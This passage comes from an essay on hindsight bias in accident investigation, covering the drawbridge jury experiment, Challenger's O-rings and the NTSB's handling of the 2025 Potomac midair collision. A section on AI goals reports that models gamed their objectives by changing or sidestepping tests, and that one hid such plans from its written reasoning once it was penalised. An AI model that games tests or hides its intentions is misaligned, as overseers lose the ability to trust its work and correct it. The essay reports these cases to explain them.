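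However, some of the change in disaster articles may be legitimate. After an accident at a power plant, reporters uncover old warnings, and an encyclopedia should include them. The Wikipedia studies cannot fully separate this kind of learning from hindsight bias, though separating them is easier in an experiment.

### A drawbridge and a flood

On the night of 21 January 1959, a rainy thaw broke up an ice jam on the Buffalo River in New York State and tore a freighter from its moorings. Temple Law School's *When a Jury Easily Predicts the Past* recounts how the freighter knocked a second ship loose, and how both drifted into a drawbridge before its operators, who had arrived late, could raise it. Ice piled up behind the wreckage, and the river flooded for miles.

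*Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995) reports an experiment based on a similar case. It is unusually useful here because Kamin and Rachlinski asked people about a specific precaution rather than a war. They randomly assigned 76 Stanford undergraduates to three groups, all of which watched slides and listened to a roughly 30-minute tape about a new drawbridge in Duluth. The city employed an operator around the clock in the busy months but did not need one for shipping in winter. An operator who stayed on through the winter could raise the bridge if ice or loose boats threatened to block the river.

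The "foresight" group of 25 students sat as members of a planning committee and decided whether the city should pay for a winter operator. The other 51 acted as jurors. They learned that the city had declined to hire one, that a barge and ice had lodged under the bridge in its first winter, and that the flood had damaged a bakery, whose owner was now suing. The same actors gave practically the same testimony in all versions. Everyone also heard the same sums. An operator cost \$100,000 a year and a flood would cost \$1 million, so the operator was worth hiring if the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above

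$$\frac{100{,}000}{1{,}000{,}000} = 10\%.$$

Six of the 25 committee members (24%) would have hired the operator, while 29 of the 51 jurors (57%) said the city should have done so. The difference of 33 percentage points is clear, but its size is uncertain because the groups were small. A rough 95% interval runs from about 11 to 55 points.

The judge also warned half of the jurors that "hindsight vision is always 20/20" and asked them to think of all the ways events could have gone differently. Of the jurors who heard the warning, 14 of 25 (56%) held the city liable, compared with 15 of 26 (58%) who did not hear it, which is not a significant difference. However, the groups were so small that even a true reduction of 20 points would be compatible with these results.

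The experiment cannot show whether the jurors or the committee were wrong. Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledge that people may underestimate dangers that have not yet materialised, which they call a "foresight bias". The testimony gives the committee some support, because the river had reached dangerous levels in 5 of the past 60 years, or about 8%, and a flood also required something to block the bridge. But five years are too few to rule out a true rate above 10%.

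There is also some doubt about which bias the experiment measured. Jurors gave higher probabilities than committee members overall, as one would expect from hindsight bias. But among people who favoured the precaution, the average estimate was 16% in the committee and 18% in the jury, and among people who opposed it, both averages were close to 7%. Some jurors may have decided to blame the city first and then chosen a number above 10% to justify it, which would be closer to outcome bias. A trial also encourages people to look for someone to blame. Kamin and Rachlinski think hindsight bias is the better explanation, and add that an organisation facing a lawsuit would have the same problem either way.

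### An accident is also evidence

One objection to this research is that people ought to change their minds after an accident, and Fischhoff conceded this in 1975. If a judge had seen four struggles exactly like the Gurkha war, two of which the Gurkhas won, and then heard of a third Gurkha victory, she could properly raise her estimate of their chance of winning above 50%.

A numerical example shows how far a sensible person should go. Imagine a new type of plant whose yearly risk of an accident is either 10% or 1%. Before the first one opens, the evidence favours the lower figure by odds of 80 to 20. The best estimate for the coming year is then

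$$0.2 \times 10\% + 0.8 \times 1\% = 2.8\%.$$

The plant has an accident in its first year. To see what this implies, picture 1,000 such cases. In 200 of them the risk is 10%, which leads to 20 accidents, and in 800 it is 1%, which leads to 8. Of the 28 accidents, 20 come from the dangerous kind of plant, so the probability that this plant is dangerous rises from 20% to 20/28, or about 71%. The estimate for the next year becomes

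$$0.714 \times 10\% + 0.286 \times 1\% \approx 7.4\%.$$

So the estimate should more than double. Suppose a safeguard costs \$50,000 a year and would prevent a loss of \$1 million. At 2.8%, the expected loss was \$28,000 a year, so the managers were right to leave the safeguard out before the accident. At 7.4%, the expected loss is \$74,000 a year, so they would be wrong to leave it out now. A reviewer who uses 7.4% to decide what to build next is learning from the accident, but one who says the managers should have used it from the start is making the hindsight error, because the accident is what raised the estimate. Even a 7.4% risk is far from "obvious", because a plant with that risk has no accident in most years.

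How much one accident should change a risk estimate depends on how uncertain people were beforehand. Baron and Hershey compare this to drawing cards. Someone who knows that a deck is ordinary learns nothing about its make-up from drawing a red card, but someone who has no idea what the deck contains does. One more injury at a robot gate should barely change an estimate based on decades of factory records. The first accident with a new technology can justify a large change in the estimate, so that is also when it would be least fair to judge people's earlier decisions by the new estimate.

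An accident can also be evidence about the people who made the decisions. Baron and Hershey accept that if one knows only that a decision ended badly, it is reasonable to suspect that somebody decided badly, citing space-shuttle accidents as an example. That suspicion is a reason to find out what the decision-makers knew. The criticism of AECL's 1983 safety analysis does not depend on hindsight, because a careful reader could have objected to its gaps before any patient was hurt. AECL's later decisions are even easier to criticise, because by then it had reports of overdoses and should have revised its estimates.

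The objection applies to Fischhoff's first experiment, in which the students were free to learn from the ending. But Kamin and Rachlinski told their jurors to use the probability based on the information available when the city made its decision. Baron and Hershey stated the 8% death rate outright, so the students could learn nothing about it from one patient's death.

### What reduces the bias

Most simple remedies for hindsight bias fail. Kamin and Rachlinski's review of earlier research found no benefit from urging people to try harder, rewarding them for unbiased answers, making the task more personally relevant or warning them about the bias. Three decades later, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* also finds that warnings have no discernible effect. In the study of people's confidence in their own performance, training people to judge their own memory did not significantly reduce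 the bias either. An investigation board cannot rely on having several members to reduce the bias. Von der Beck cites experiments in which groups showed at least as much hindsight bias as individuals.

Making people work out how things could have gone differently is more promising. Roese and Vohs conclude that considering other causal explanations can reduce the bias. In the successful experiments that Kamin and Rachlinski cite, participants had to give reasons why another outcome might have occurred or list facts that supported it. The judge in the drawbridge trial only asked jurors to think about alternatives, and some may not have done so. An accident board could therefore write down, for each finding, what else the same warning sign could have meant at the time. These methods have reduced the bias but not eliminated it.

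The recent paper *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* reports a more encouraging result. People first judged the probability of an actual outcome from a hindsight perspective, giving it 59% on average. They then judged it from a foresight perspective and gave it 49%, a drop as large as the usual bias. Perhaps people can recover more of their foresight view than psychologists assumed, if the contrast between the two questions is clear enough. This is hard to reconcile with the drawbridge jurors, who were also explicitly told to use only earlier information. But the jurors answered only one question and had a defendant in front of them.

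Keeping the outcome from the people who judge the decision is the one method that should work completely. Legal scholars have proposed splitting a trial so that jurors rule on a precaution before they learn what happened. But Kamin and Rachlinski point out that jurors can guess from the existence of a trial that something went wrong. Engineers might find it easier to hide the outcome. A board could mix the design documents from before an accident with documents from similar systems that never failed, and ask outside engineers which hazards they would pay to remove. This would not work for a famous accident, because the engineers would recognise it.

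### What the bias does to adoption

When an accident seems easy to foresee after the fact, the people involved seem careless, and reviewers may recommend disciplining or retraining them instead of redesigning the system. The Therac-25 operator in Hamilton who kept pressing the key to proceed looks careless in hindsight, although this was normal practice. A reviewer who accepts the operator's mistake as the explanation has no reason to question the key's design. *When common cognitive biases impact debriefing conversations* describes a similar danger in medical training, where instructors who know how a simulated case ends may offer unfounded explanations without exploring why the trainees acted as they did.

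Experiments have shown that how much people blame a decision-maker depends on the outcome. The drawbridge jurors blamed the city for a choice that most of the committee would have made, and Aiyer and colleagues found that people's ratings of the decision-maker's responsibility also varied with the outcome. The claim that this blame leads an organisation to skip the redesign is an inference. It fits Leveson's observation that investigators often stopped once they had someone to blame, but none of these experiments asked participants to redesign a machine.

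A manager who believes that every competent engineer already knew to keep a hardware interlock may also see no reason to budget for fitting one to older machines or testing the existing ones. Fischhoff argued in 1975 that people who are unaware of how an outcome has changed their views may be less able to learn from it. In his 2025 review, he describes hindsight bias as underestimating how much one has to learn. He adds that it makes complete surprises rarer, and that such surprises might lead people to question their judgement.

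This argument is still untested, because the experiments measured probabilities, ratings and verdicts, and did not examine how a lesson affects budgets or test programmes. There is some reason to expect the opposite. The jurors were more willing than the committee to say that the city should have paid for the operator, and Kamin and Rachlinski predict that organisations which fear such verdicts will spend more on precautions than the risk justifies. Both effects could occur together if companies buy the safeguard that would have prevented the last accident but neglect to check that it works. Researchers could test this by giving safety managers a fixed budget and the same principle to apply, telling only half of them about the accident behind it, and comparing how much each group sets aside for installation and for testing.

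## How to check whether the danger was known beforehand

Hindsight makes dangers look more foreseeable than they were, but people did foresee some of them. Reviewers who ignore this bias will blame people for missing dangers nobody could have foreseen, but if they suspect it in every case, they will excuse managers who were warned. To avoid both errors, reviewers need documents written before the accident, including documents about dangers that never caused harm.

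### Ignored or unforeseeable

The British sociologist Barry Turner argued in *Man-Made Disasters* (1978) that disasters have an incubation period, often lasting several years. During that time, events that contradict people's beliefs about a hazard accumulate, but nobody connects them. The people who know about different events may not talk to each other, or experts may dismiss a complaint because it comes from an outsider.

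In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue that the hazards behind catastrophes such as Chernobyl, Bhopal and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger were well known, but that social, political and economic pressures kept people from acting on them. They call it a misconception that these were freak accidents. One of their clearest examples is Silicon Valley Bank. Its risk department found in a stress test that a rise in interest rates would hurt the bank's bond portfolio, and responded by changing the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss, which set off a run that destroyed it.

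The American sociologist Charles Perrow took a different view in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He argued that in a system whose parts interact in complicated ways and affect each other quickly, small failures will sometimes combine in a way that no designer or operator could have anticipated. One of Kroll and colleagues' examples fits Perrow's theory better than theirs. On a later shuttle mission, a crack turned a diode in a sensor circuit into a capacitor, and each of the control modules then interpreted the sensors differently. An engineer who knew that diodes crack could still have failed to foresee this effect.

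In *Reconstructing human contributions to accidents*, Dekker (2002) questions how investigators decide that a danger was visible. The official report on the Cali crash, for example, attributed the pilots' errors partly to haste. Its evidence included a request to keep the speed up and, ten minutes later, a remark that they would have to "scramble to get down". Dekker objects that the investigators took such fragments from more than half an hour of flying and ignored what happened in between. The aircraft's manufacturer also listed the instruments that would have revealed the wrong turn. Citing David Woods and colleagues, Dekker replies that data can be available in a cockpit without being observable to a pilot busy with several other tasks.

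The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Kroll and colleagues also cite Perrow's point that designers who had foreseen a failure would probably have redesigned the system, and they advise assuming that operators did their best with the information they had. Both points are hard to reconcile with the claim that the hazards were well known, unless the people who knew about them were not in a position to act. So besides finding out whether somebody knew, a reviewer has to ask who knew and how the warning compared with all the others at the time.

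### Four questions

1. Did anyone write the principle down before the accident? The document needs a date, and it must be specific enough to pick out this hazard. "Seals can leak" is true of every seal.
2. Did it reach the people who decided? A warning may reach them in a weakened form, so the reviewer should read the version that they received.
3. How many similar warnings came to nothing? Investigators rarely collect these, because nobody opens an inquiry into an accident that did not happen.
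4. What would acting on all of them have cost? At the time, nobody could have acted only on the warnings that turned out to be right.

The NASA history *Power to Explore* summarizes the official verdict as finding that Challenger's managers "had known (or should have known)" about the hazard. These are two separate accusations. The first two questions establish whether the managers knew, but all four are needed to establish whether they should have acted.

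Suppose the staff of a chemical plant file 200 similar warnings over ten years, and 2 of them precede an accident. When each warning arrived, the chance that it was a real one was

$$\frac{2}{200} = 1\%.$$

On the day the relevant warning arrived, it deserved to be given a 1% chance of being right, like each of the other 199 warnings in the file. It looks unmistakable after the accident, when investigators pull it out of the file.

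Now suppose that shutting down the plant to investigate costs \$1 million and an accident costs \$50 million. With a 1% chance of an accident, a single warning represents an expected loss of \$500,000, which is less than the cost of a shutdown. Shutting down for all 200 warnings would cost \$200 million and prevent \$100 million in losses.

The managers may still be at fault, because they may have had a cheaper option. Imagine an inspection that costs \$50,000, never misses a real danger and clears 90% of the false alarms. Inspecting all 200 warnings costs \$10 million and leaves 22, of which 2 are real. Each of the 22 now has a 9% chance of being real, and shutting down for all of them costs \$22 million. The managers would have spent \$32 million to avoid losing \$100 million, so although they were right not to shut down at every warning, they were wrong to do nothing. Deciding when a warning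 justifies action is a research problem of its own, and *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation*, a National Academies paper, offers an analytical framework for it.

The 1% estimate is also uncertain, because two accidents among 200 warnings are compatible with a true rate from about 0.1% to 3.6%. And it applies only if the 200 warnings looked alike. If 10 of them came with photographs of damage, and both warnings that preceded accidents were among those 10, the estimate for a warning with photographs would be 20%. A reviewer who knows the outcome can always find some feature that sets the right warning apart, so a feature should count only if people had reason to consider it important beforehand.

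### The O-rings

Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and all seven people aboard died. Hot gas had leaked through a joint between two segments of the right-hand booster rocket. Each joint had two rubber seals called O-rings, the second as a backup for the first. Morton Thiokol made the boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center managed the contract.

The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* traces the problem with the booster joint to 1977. In a pressure test that year, the joint opened slightly instead of closing as engineers had expected, which loosened the seals. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, wrote in October that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable. In January 1978, he warned of hot gas leaks and "resulting catastrophic failure" in a memo he wrote for his superior's signature.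 The commission found no reply to it, or to a stronger memo a year later.

From June 1977, NASA had even made the general principle a requirement for most shuttle subsystems, which had to be able to survive a failure and still end the mission safely. In December 1982 Marshall accepted that the second O-ring might not seal once the joint had opened, and reclassified the joint as a single point of failure. The joint now broke the rule, so NASA headquarters granted it a waiver in March 1983. For the joint, then, the answer to the first question is plainly yes.

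Warnings about the shuttle's O-rings reached senior NASA officials, but with a reassuring conclusion. Michael Weeks, the official who signed the waiver, told the Rogers Commission that people in the programme had regarded the booster as "probably one of the least worrisome things we had". NASA's chief engineer testified that he would have insisted on a new design had he known that the backup seal was unreliable. In February 1985 Marshall's managers received an 18-page analysis of O-ring damage that listed cold as a factor. The version for the top-level review was a single chart that did not mention temperature. That August, Thiokol and Marshall gave headquarters a full history of the damage. They urged faster work on a remedy but concluded that it was safe to keep flying. The commission thought this history detailed enough to require a correction before the next flight.

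### How damage became normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the launch decision for her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*. She called what had happened the "normalization of deviance". Kroll and colleagues describe this as accepting a degraded condition as normal because it has no immediate visible consequences.

The commission's measurements show this process. The designers had not expected hot gas to touch the O-rings. On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, gas burned 0.053 inches into one. After more damage in February 1984, Thiokol calculated that the burning could not go deeper than 0.090 inches. In a laboratory test, a ring with 0.095 inches missing had still sealed, so managers approved the next flight with a margin of about 5%. In April 1985, gas burned 0.171 inches into a ring in a different joint, at the booster's nozzle, and that ring never sealed. In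 response, Marshall placed a formal constraint on launches, but its booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, then waived it for six flights in a row.

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, compared this to Russian roulette. A rocket with a 2% chance of failing on each launch has a

$$0.98^{24} \approx 62\%$$

chance of surviving 24 launches, the number that the shuttle had completed before Challenger's last. A clean record of that length therefore says little about whether the risk is 2% or close to zero.

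The simpler, more popular story, that engineers warned of the danger and managers ignored them, does not fit most of the eight years between the 1977 test and the launch. The story was in print by February 1986, when the Los Angeles Times reported, under the headline *Shuttle Launch Was Warned About Cold*, that engineers had suggested a minimum temperature. But in the late 1970s, engineers at NASA objected to the joint while Thiokol's engineers defended it. Roger Boisjoly, who later became the best-known opponent of the launch, testified that one set of test results had been "my comfort basis of continuing to fly under normal circumstances". In December 1985, Marshall asked Thiokol to close long-open problems. Brian Russell, a Thiokol engineer, then wrote to his company's project director to request closure of the O-ring problem, although his own team was still working on it. He told the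 commission he did this "because I was asked to do it."

Vaughan's account explains those years better than the popular story does, because it doesn't require anyone to have knowingly gambled with the crew's lives, but it explains the last six months less well. In July 1985 Boisjoly wrote to Thiokol's head of engineering that the accepted position on the joint was mistaken and that a failure could kill people. In October his colleague Robert Ebeling began a report with the word "HELP!" By then at least some engineers had stopped seeing the damage as normal, so the popular story is partly true of those months.

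### The night before the launch

On 27 January, the forecast for launch time was about 26 °F (−3 °C). In the coldest earlier launch, in January 1985, the O-rings were at 53 °F. In a telephone conference on the evening of the 27th, Thiokol's engineers recommended not launching below 53 °F. The Rogers Commission's report reprints long passages of testimony about the call.

The engineers argued that cold rubber is harder and takes longer to seal. On the 53 °F flight, gas had blown past the first ring in two joints and left jet-black soot. They had also bench-tested how quickly an O-ring springs back when the metal moves away from it. At 100 °F the ring stayed in contact, at 75 °F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50 °F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test.

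But someone on the call pointed out that gas had also blown past a ring on a flight at 75 °F. When asked to quantify his concern, Boisjoly said he couldn't. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy complained that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch and that NASA might have to wait until April.

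Thiokol's managers talked in private for about thirty minutes. One of them told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol then recommended launching. Lund later explained that his team had always had to prove to Marshall that the booster was ready to fly, but that night they had tried to prove that it would fail, and could not. This change in the burden of proof probably determined the recommendation, because the evidence was too ambiguous to prove either that the booster was ready or that it would fail.

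Mulloy did not mention the argument to the shuttle programme's top managers, because he considered it settled at his level. The commission concluded that those managers would very probably not have launched if they had known all the facts. The commission may be right, but hindsight distorts such judgements, and several officials who said they would have objected were testifying after seven people had died.

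### The flights without damage

The engineers and managers discussed a plot of earlier flights with O-ring damage in the joints between segments. There were seven such flights, at temperatures from 53 to 75 °F, and the two with the most damage were at opposite ends of the range, so the plot suggested that temperature made no difference. *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*, a reanalysis by Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989), explains that whoever drew the plot had left out the flights without damage, on the assumption that those flights contained no information about temperature. This explanation is in the paper's introduction, which Cherry reprints in *Challenger*, a handout for statistics students.

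With those flights included, the pattern is much clearer. NASA had recovered the boosters from 23 of the 24 flights. All four flights below 65 °F had damage, compared with 3 of the 19 warmer ones. If temperature had no effect, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is

$$\frac{\binom{7}{4}}{\binom{23}{4}} = \frac{35}{8855} \approx 0.4\%.$$

The usual account omits that from February 1984, NASA tested these joints for leaks at a higher air pressure, which could blow holes in the protective putty and let hot gas reach the rings. All four cold flights came after this change, so the higher pressure might explain their damage. One can check this by comparing only the 15 flights after the change, using the commission's table. All four cold flights had damage, compared with 2 of the 11 warmer ones, a difference that would arise by chance about 1% of the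 time. Temperature still seems to matter, although both calculations slightly overstate the evidence because someone who already knew the answer chose the 65 °F dividing line.

Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley estimated that a catastrophic joint failure had a probability of at least 13% at 31 °F, the temperature of Challenger's O-rings, and about 2% at 60 °F. The figure for 31 °F is uncertain because it is extrapolated from flights at least 22 degrees warmer. But even if the true probability was several times lower, few people would accept that risk for an avoidable launch.

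The data and statistical methods needed to calculate these numbers existed on 27 January, but nobody at the conference knew the numbers. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) blames NASA's resistance to probabilistic risk analysis, and quotes the agency's former head of reliability as saying that "statistics don't count for anything". Boisjoly reached the right conclusion for good physical reasons, but he lacked the analysis that would have answered the objection about the 75 °F flight.

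### Were the warnings false alarms?

A reviewer should count near misses as evidence of danger, and count a warning as a false alarm only if it turned out to be baseless. Before Challenger, seven flights with damaged O-rings in these joints had landed safely, and Mulloy and his colleagues reasoned, roughly, that seven warnings had come to nothing. But each damaged ring was a partial failure of a part whose complete failure would be fatal. These warnings were no more false alarms than a smoke detector going off for a fire that later burns itself out.

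A fair count would also include other parts of the shuttle. According to the Rogers Commission, any component that did not meet the fail-safe rule needed a waiver, so a waiver alone did not single out the O-rings. Some of the other worries were also justified. *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation* reports that after the Challenger accident, the head of NASA's mission-safety office and some astronauts worried about the tiles that shielded the shuttle from re-entry heat. In 2003 Columbia broke up on re-entry because a piece of foam had damaged the heat protection on its wing.

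The fourth question has different answers for the joint and the cold. Thiokol's engineers thought some long-term solutions for the joint would take several years, and grounding the shuttle for that long would have been very expensive. They had also proposed quicker measures, such as thicker metal shims to tighten the joint. A rule against launching below 53 °F would have cost far less, because it would have stopped none of the 24 earlier flights. Even a 65 °F rule would have delayed only four. Shuttles had launched in January and February at 53 °F, 57 °F and 58 °F, which was hard to reconcile with Mulloy's fear of waiting until April.

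Challenger therefore supports Turner and Kroll and colleagues on the main point, since engineers had known about the faulty joint for more than eight years. The effect of cold is a less clear case, because some engineers recognised it but the plot in front of them hid the best evidence. The decision to launch was still poor given what was known that evening, because waiting for warmer weather would have done so little harm that even a weak warning justified the delay.

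### The goal a machine is given

The same questions apply to the AI safety principle that a system optimises the goal it is given, which may not be the goal its designers intended. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, described this danger in 1960 in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. He argued that if people cannot effectively interfere with a machine once it is running, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want.

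Wiener's version is too general to guide an engineer's checks. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) is more specific, describing a hypothetical cleaning robot that earns a reward whenever it sees no mess and so might shut off its cameras. Later that year OpenAI described a real example, in which a program learning to play a boat-racing game earned points for hitting targets along the course. Instead of finishing the race, the program drove in circles and hit the same targets repeatedly.

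The warning reached decision-makers. Dario Amodei, the first author of *Concrete Problems*, now runs Anthropic, and his co-author John Schulman helped found OpenAI. Both companies have since reported the problem in their own models. In 2025 Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes passed programming tests by returning the expected answers without solving the general problem, or by changing the tests. That year OpenAI's researchers also reported that a model in training had learned to end a program early so that the tests never ran. When they penalised the model for mentioning such plans in its written reasoning, it learned to carry them out without mentioning them.

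A designer who knows the principle may still not recognise a case of it. Kroll and colleagues describe a model that selected patients for extra medical care. Its developers used patients' past health costs to measure how ill they were. In the United States, Black patients spend far less than others with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. The developers had been explicitly concerned about bias, but did not see that their choice of measure would cause it. Dekker's distinction applies here because the relevant facts were available to the developers but not obvious to them.

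To answer the third question, developers can estimate how often a behaviour occurs separately from how much harm it would do. Almost every trained system has a goal that only approximates what its developers want, and often the difference is unimportant. A warning that a system's goal is imperfect therefore gives little idea of how dangerous that system is. But developers can count specific behaviours before a release. If reviewers examine 200 programming tasks and find that the model tampered with the tests in 2 of them, they can estimate the rate at 1% without waiting for an accident. Estimating how much harm the tampering would do in use is much harder.

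A developer can keep some of the tests where the model cannot read or change them. This exposes many of the shortcuts and is far less burdensome than refusing to train any model on an imperfect goal, which would mean training no models at all. This precaution would not have helped with the health-care model, whose developers needed to compare its scores with how ill the patients actually were.

AI developers therefore cannot reasonably claim to be surprised that a model exploits a badly specified goal, though they may still be surprised by the form this takes in a particular product. Judging whether that surprise is excusable requires a dated list of the warnings the developer received, including those it dismissed, with the reason for each decision and what it would have cost to act. Most accident investigators never see such records.

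## Why accepted recommendations go unbuilt for years

In American transport, the investigators who show that a danger exists cannot order the remedy. They work for the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency. Its chairwoman told lawmakers in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026) that Congress has charged the agency with finding the probable cause of every civil aviation accident in the country and of specified types of accident on railways, roads, waterways and pipelines.

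### What "accepted" means

After an investigation, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) sends recommendations to whoever could prevent the next accident, which may be a regulator, a company or the armed forces. In aviation, only the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can turn a recommendation into a binding rule. In letters sent on 17 February 2026, the NTSB urged the recipients to act and wrote that it "would appreciate a response within 90 days" (NTSB, 2026). The law requires the Transportation Department, which includes the FAA, to reply, but the department may refuse a recommendation if it gives reasons.

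This arrangement keeps the board from having to investigate its own rules, as it eventually would if it wrote them. It also lets the board recommend whatever it thinks would prevent an accident without first showing that the benefit is worth the money. A regulator usually has to show that before it issues an expensive rule, so the two agencies can disagree even when both are doing their jobs properly.

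For many years the board has put its acceptance rate at a little over 80%. The meaning of this figure depends on how the board grades replies to its recommendations. Its report on a collision in Washington, NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), contains several examples of these grades. "Open—Acceptable Response" means that the board approves of the recipient's plan. "Closed—Acceptable Action" means that the recipient has reported what it did and the board is satisfied. An acceptance rate based on closed recommendations leaves out all those that are still open. It also counts a remedy that took fifteen years the same as one that took two months.

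The acceptance rate can obscure an important refusal. Three of the four recipients of a 2016 recommendation accepted it, a rate of 75%, but the fourth was the FAA, which runs the national air traffic service. After two midair collisions in the summer of 2015, in South Carolina and San Diego, the board had asked the FAA and three companies that run control towers under contract to use both accidents in training controllers. The companies did so, and the board closed their cases as acceptable in 2018 and 2019. The FAA replied that all its controllers had by then completed a course in "threat and error management", which covers noticing risks early and dealing with them. It first said it could share no further details, then wrote in 2022 that it did not intend to include the two collisions. The board closed the FAA's case as unacceptable in 2023. When investigators later interviewed controllers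 at the Washington tower, none of them recognised the course's term.

### Seventeen years of ADS-B In

Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast (ADS-B) has two parts. ADS-B Out broadcasts an aircraft's position, which usually comes from satellites. ADS-B In receives broadcasts from other aircraft and shows their positions to the pilots, in some versions with spoken warnings. Since January 2020 the FAA has required ADS-B Out above 10,000 feet and around the busier airports, but it has never required ADS-B In.

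The NTSB first called for ADS-B In across the country in a letter of 14 February 2008. CBS News' *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz* also gives 2008, while Senator Ted Cruz, quoted in AVweb's *Moran, Cruz Urge House Action on ROTOR Act*, dates the board's calls to the past two decades. His account has some basis too, because in 2006 and 2007 the board recommended tracking equipment of this general kind for flights in the Gulf and in remote parts of Hawaii and Alaska. The 2008 letter was a comment on a rule the FAA had proposed, and it contained no numbered recommendation for the FAA to accept or reject. The board did not formally recommend ADS-B In for all aircraft that must carry ADS-B Out until February 2026.

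| Date | Event, as the NTSB records it |
|---|---|
| October 2007 | The FAA proposes to require ADS-B Out but not ADS-B In |
| February 2008 | The NTSB objects that ADS-B In would improve safety at once, especially near airports |
| 2012 | Congress orders the FAA to begin a rule requiring ADS-B In in crowded airspace by 2020 |
| 2014 | A technical committee completes standards for the equipment; the FAA plans a final rule for 2022 |
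| 2018 | Congress repeals its order before the FAA has issued any rule |
| May 2021 | After two sightseeing aircraft collide in Alaska, the NTSB recommends ADS-B In for air tours in busy areas and for charter and commuter operators |
| June 2023 | The FAA replies that its existing requirements are adequate |
| November 2024 | The FAA repeats this answer |

Congress wanted the receivers in use two years before the FAA planned to finish its rule. Congress then dropped the order, so it shares responsibility for the delay. By then, a standard for the equipment had existed for four years. The FAA last refused on 6 November 2024, twelve weeks before the collision.

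### The collision over the Potomac

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter was flying down the Potomac past Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport on Route 4, a published helicopter route along the river's east bank. A regional jet flying from Wichita for American Airlines was about to land on runway 33, and its approach crossed the river. The controller told the helicopter's crew about the jet. They answered twice that they had it in sight and would keep clear of it themselves, a procedure called visual separation. But the jet was one of five aeroplanes approaching in the dark, and they may have been looking at a different one. The two aircraft collided at about 278 feet, killing all 67 people aboard.

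A helicopter over the bank at the route's maximum height of 200 feet would have passed about 75 feet below a jet on the normal path to runway 33, and closer if it drifted out over the water. Three pilots from the helicopter's battalion told investigators they had assumed that keeping to the published heights kept them clear of airliners, but according to the FAA, the routes were not designed to do that.

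Controllers at the airport had recognised the danger years earlier. In 2013 a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area, and the tower formed a working group on helicopters. The group proposed moving or removing this stretch of Route 4, and repeated the proposal in later years. Its members recalled that senior managers never explained why the changes weren't made. The group also asked the FAA to mark the most dangerous places on the helicopter chart as "hotspots". The FAA refused, saying that the term applied to ground movements and that the chart's specification did not provide for it.

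The FAA also had plenty of data on close encounters. Its radar records from January 2018 to February 2025 include 348 occasions on which a helicopter on Route 4 or the adjoining Route 1 came within 500 feet of an aeroplane. Another FAA system, which automatically flags risky encounters, produced 874 reports for the area between June 2022 and May 2025. The staff who reviewed these reports mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule, and they classified none as a near collision. The FAA's own orders called for a yearly review of the helicopter routes, but the agency could not produce a record of one for Washington.

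The FAA removed this stretch of Route 4 from its charts on 14 March 2025, six weeks after the collision and three days after an urgent request from the NTSB. Police and medical helicopters need a way through the city, so the board asked for an alternative route at the same time. But removing the stretch required no new equipment, and the record contains no evidence that it would have been harder to do in 2013.

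The final report lists the position of the route first among the probable causes, along with the FAA's failure to review it and to act on recommendations about the risk. The failure to adopt ADS-B In is listed later as a contributing factor. The report makes 50 new recommendations, numbered A-26-8 to A-26-57: 33 to the FAA, 8 to the Army and 9 to other bodies. Counts of 52 probably include the two urgent recommendations of March 2025.

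### What 59 seconds would have been worth

The jet carried an older collision-avoidance system called TCAS. About 20 seconds before the collision, it announced "Traffic, traffic" without giving the traffic's location. TCAS can also issue instructions to climb or descend, but its designers suppressed them below 900 feet during a descent to avoid nuisance alarms.

The NTSB simulated the same approach with an ADS-B system that gives spoken warnings. The crew would have heard a first alert 59 seconds before the collision that traffic was straight ahead, lower, three miles away and descending. A second alert at 35 seconds would also have told them where to look.

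It is less certain that the pilots would have avoided the helicopter. Their airline had trained them not to manoeuvre on a traffic warning alone, and they were busy with a late change of runway. The helicopter was also not broadcasting its position that night, so the jet would have had to receive it another way, such as from a ground station that relays radar data. The board said only that better information "could have enabled them to take earlier action".

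The helicopter's pilots had a form of ADS-B In through an app on their tablets. In another simulation, the app would have issued a warning 48 seconds before the collision. But the tablets were probably strapped to the pilots' thighs, and the sound did not reach their helmets. The pilots were flying low at night in night-vision goggles and would have had little time to look down. The board therefore now asks for a receiver with alerts that the crew can hear.

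Another simulation tested a newer system on the jet, modified to instruct pilots to climb or descend at heights as low as 300 feet. It reduced the risk of a near collision by more than 90%. ADS-B In might therefore have prevented the accident, and the modified system probably would have. Closing the route would have kept the helicopter out of the jet's path.

### Two bills and an objection from the Pentagon

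At the board's hearing on the collision, a senior FAA official said that the agency now supported requiring ADS-B In for new aircraft and for all aircraft that must carry ADS-B Out. The equipment had changed little since November 2024, when the agency refused to require it. Congress also took up the subject again when Cruz and Senator Maria Cantwell proposed the ROTOR Act, which would require ADS-B In by the end of 2031 and limit the military's freedom to fly without broadcasting. The Senate passed it unanimously in December 2025. The Pentagon supported it at the time, according to KSL's *Senate unanimously approves military helicopter safety legislation*.

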